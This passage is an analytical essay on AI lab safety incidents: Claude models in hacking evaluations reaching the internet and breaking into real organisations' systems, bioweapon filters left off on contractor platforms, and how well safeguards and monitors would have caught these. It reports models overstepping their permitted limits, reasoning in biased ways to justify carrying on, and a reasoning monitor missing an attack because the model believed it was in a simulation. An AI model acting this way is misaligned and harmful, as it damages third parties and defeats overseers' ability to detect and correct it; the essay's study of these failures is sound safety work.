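OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, in 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The models had been instructed that they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left it open.

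The earliest of these incidents dated from April, about three months before the search. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything. In August, while gathering records for METR, the company found a fourth incident that had gone undetected since January. It then searched about 481 million records, had an AI model examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other cases as severe.

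Anthropic wrote in September that its testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and that had no solution within the permitted limits. However, it had seen milder forms of both behaviours it blamed: recklessness in pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on.

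It was also unclear at first what kind of failure this was. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that the real systems were part of a simulation. By September it had decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Its August list of pathways excluded honest mistakes, so the same conduct could fall outside the list under the July interpretation but within its subject under the September one.

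Anthropic had spent much of the spring strengthening its security, but said that this work had not covered tests, especially those run by outside partners. It had largely relied on one layer of protection, the setup of the test environment, so a single mistake was enough to defeat it. Two independent layers that each stopped 90% of attempts would together stop 99%, including attempts of unlisted kinds. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing, so the weakness was not limited to one company.

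### Filters that were not running

Anthropic's list included biological weapons from the start, and the company had built filters to stop its models from helping people make them. But from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access during those eleven months.

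Anthropic had foreseen the danger but not this route to it, and later wrote that its February 2026 risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Routine reviews could not have caught the gap, because the same error kept the unfiltered conversations out of the review system. Anthropic published its February rating of "very low" while the gap was still open, and later changed it to "low".

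To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had an AI model check everything the contractors and its own staff had written there. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the 378 from outside safety testers, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Because they read only 30 of the 378, up to about 35 of those could still have been concerning, but the result makes large-scale misuse unlikely. Anthropic concluded that the gap probably had not raised the real-world risk, but that other undiscovered gaps were now more likely.

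Even an excellent filter can fail to stop an unlisted pathway if nobody has switched it on where that pathway runs. Improving the filter doesn't fix this. Someone has to look for the places it doesn't cover, and that search, like the original list, may be incomplete.

### How well the existing safeguards would have worked

Customer safeguards were also off in the hacking tests because the companies wanted to measure their models' full capabilities. Both companies later checked whether those safeguards would have helped. Their findings are the closest thing so far to a measurement of whether safeguards stop pathways they weren't built for, since engineers had built these safeguards before anyone knew about the incidents.

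Anthropic found that the filters it uses to block hacking by customers would have stopped all three of its main incidents. Another safeguard, which blocks dangerous actions by AI agents, would have stopped two of them. OpenAI found that a similar reviewing system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records it tested. In preliminary experiments, its models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell by more than 99% when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

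Filters meant for human hackers also worked on models that were attacking without human direction, which supports the defenders of lists. But three successes out of three are compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%, and the companies ran these checks themselves. Anthropic's new monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, also catches the behaviour reliably, but the company built it after the incidents and so already knew what it had to catch.

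Training seems to carry over less completely. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If all unlisted harm fell in the same proportion, 0.75 of the 2 units would remain. Anthropic is cautious about the simulation results because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. Anthropic also kept a test of biased reasoning out of training, and found that more alignment training on other tasks improved models' results on it. This is a held-out test in Mowshowitz's sense, but it covers only one known weakness.

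One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the incident that worried the company most. The monitor is an AI model that reads another model's written reasoning after the fact and looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness. In this incident, a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation led Claude Mythos 5 to carry out an attack. The model had repeatedly stated this belief in its reasoning, which convinced the monitor that no real harm was taking place.
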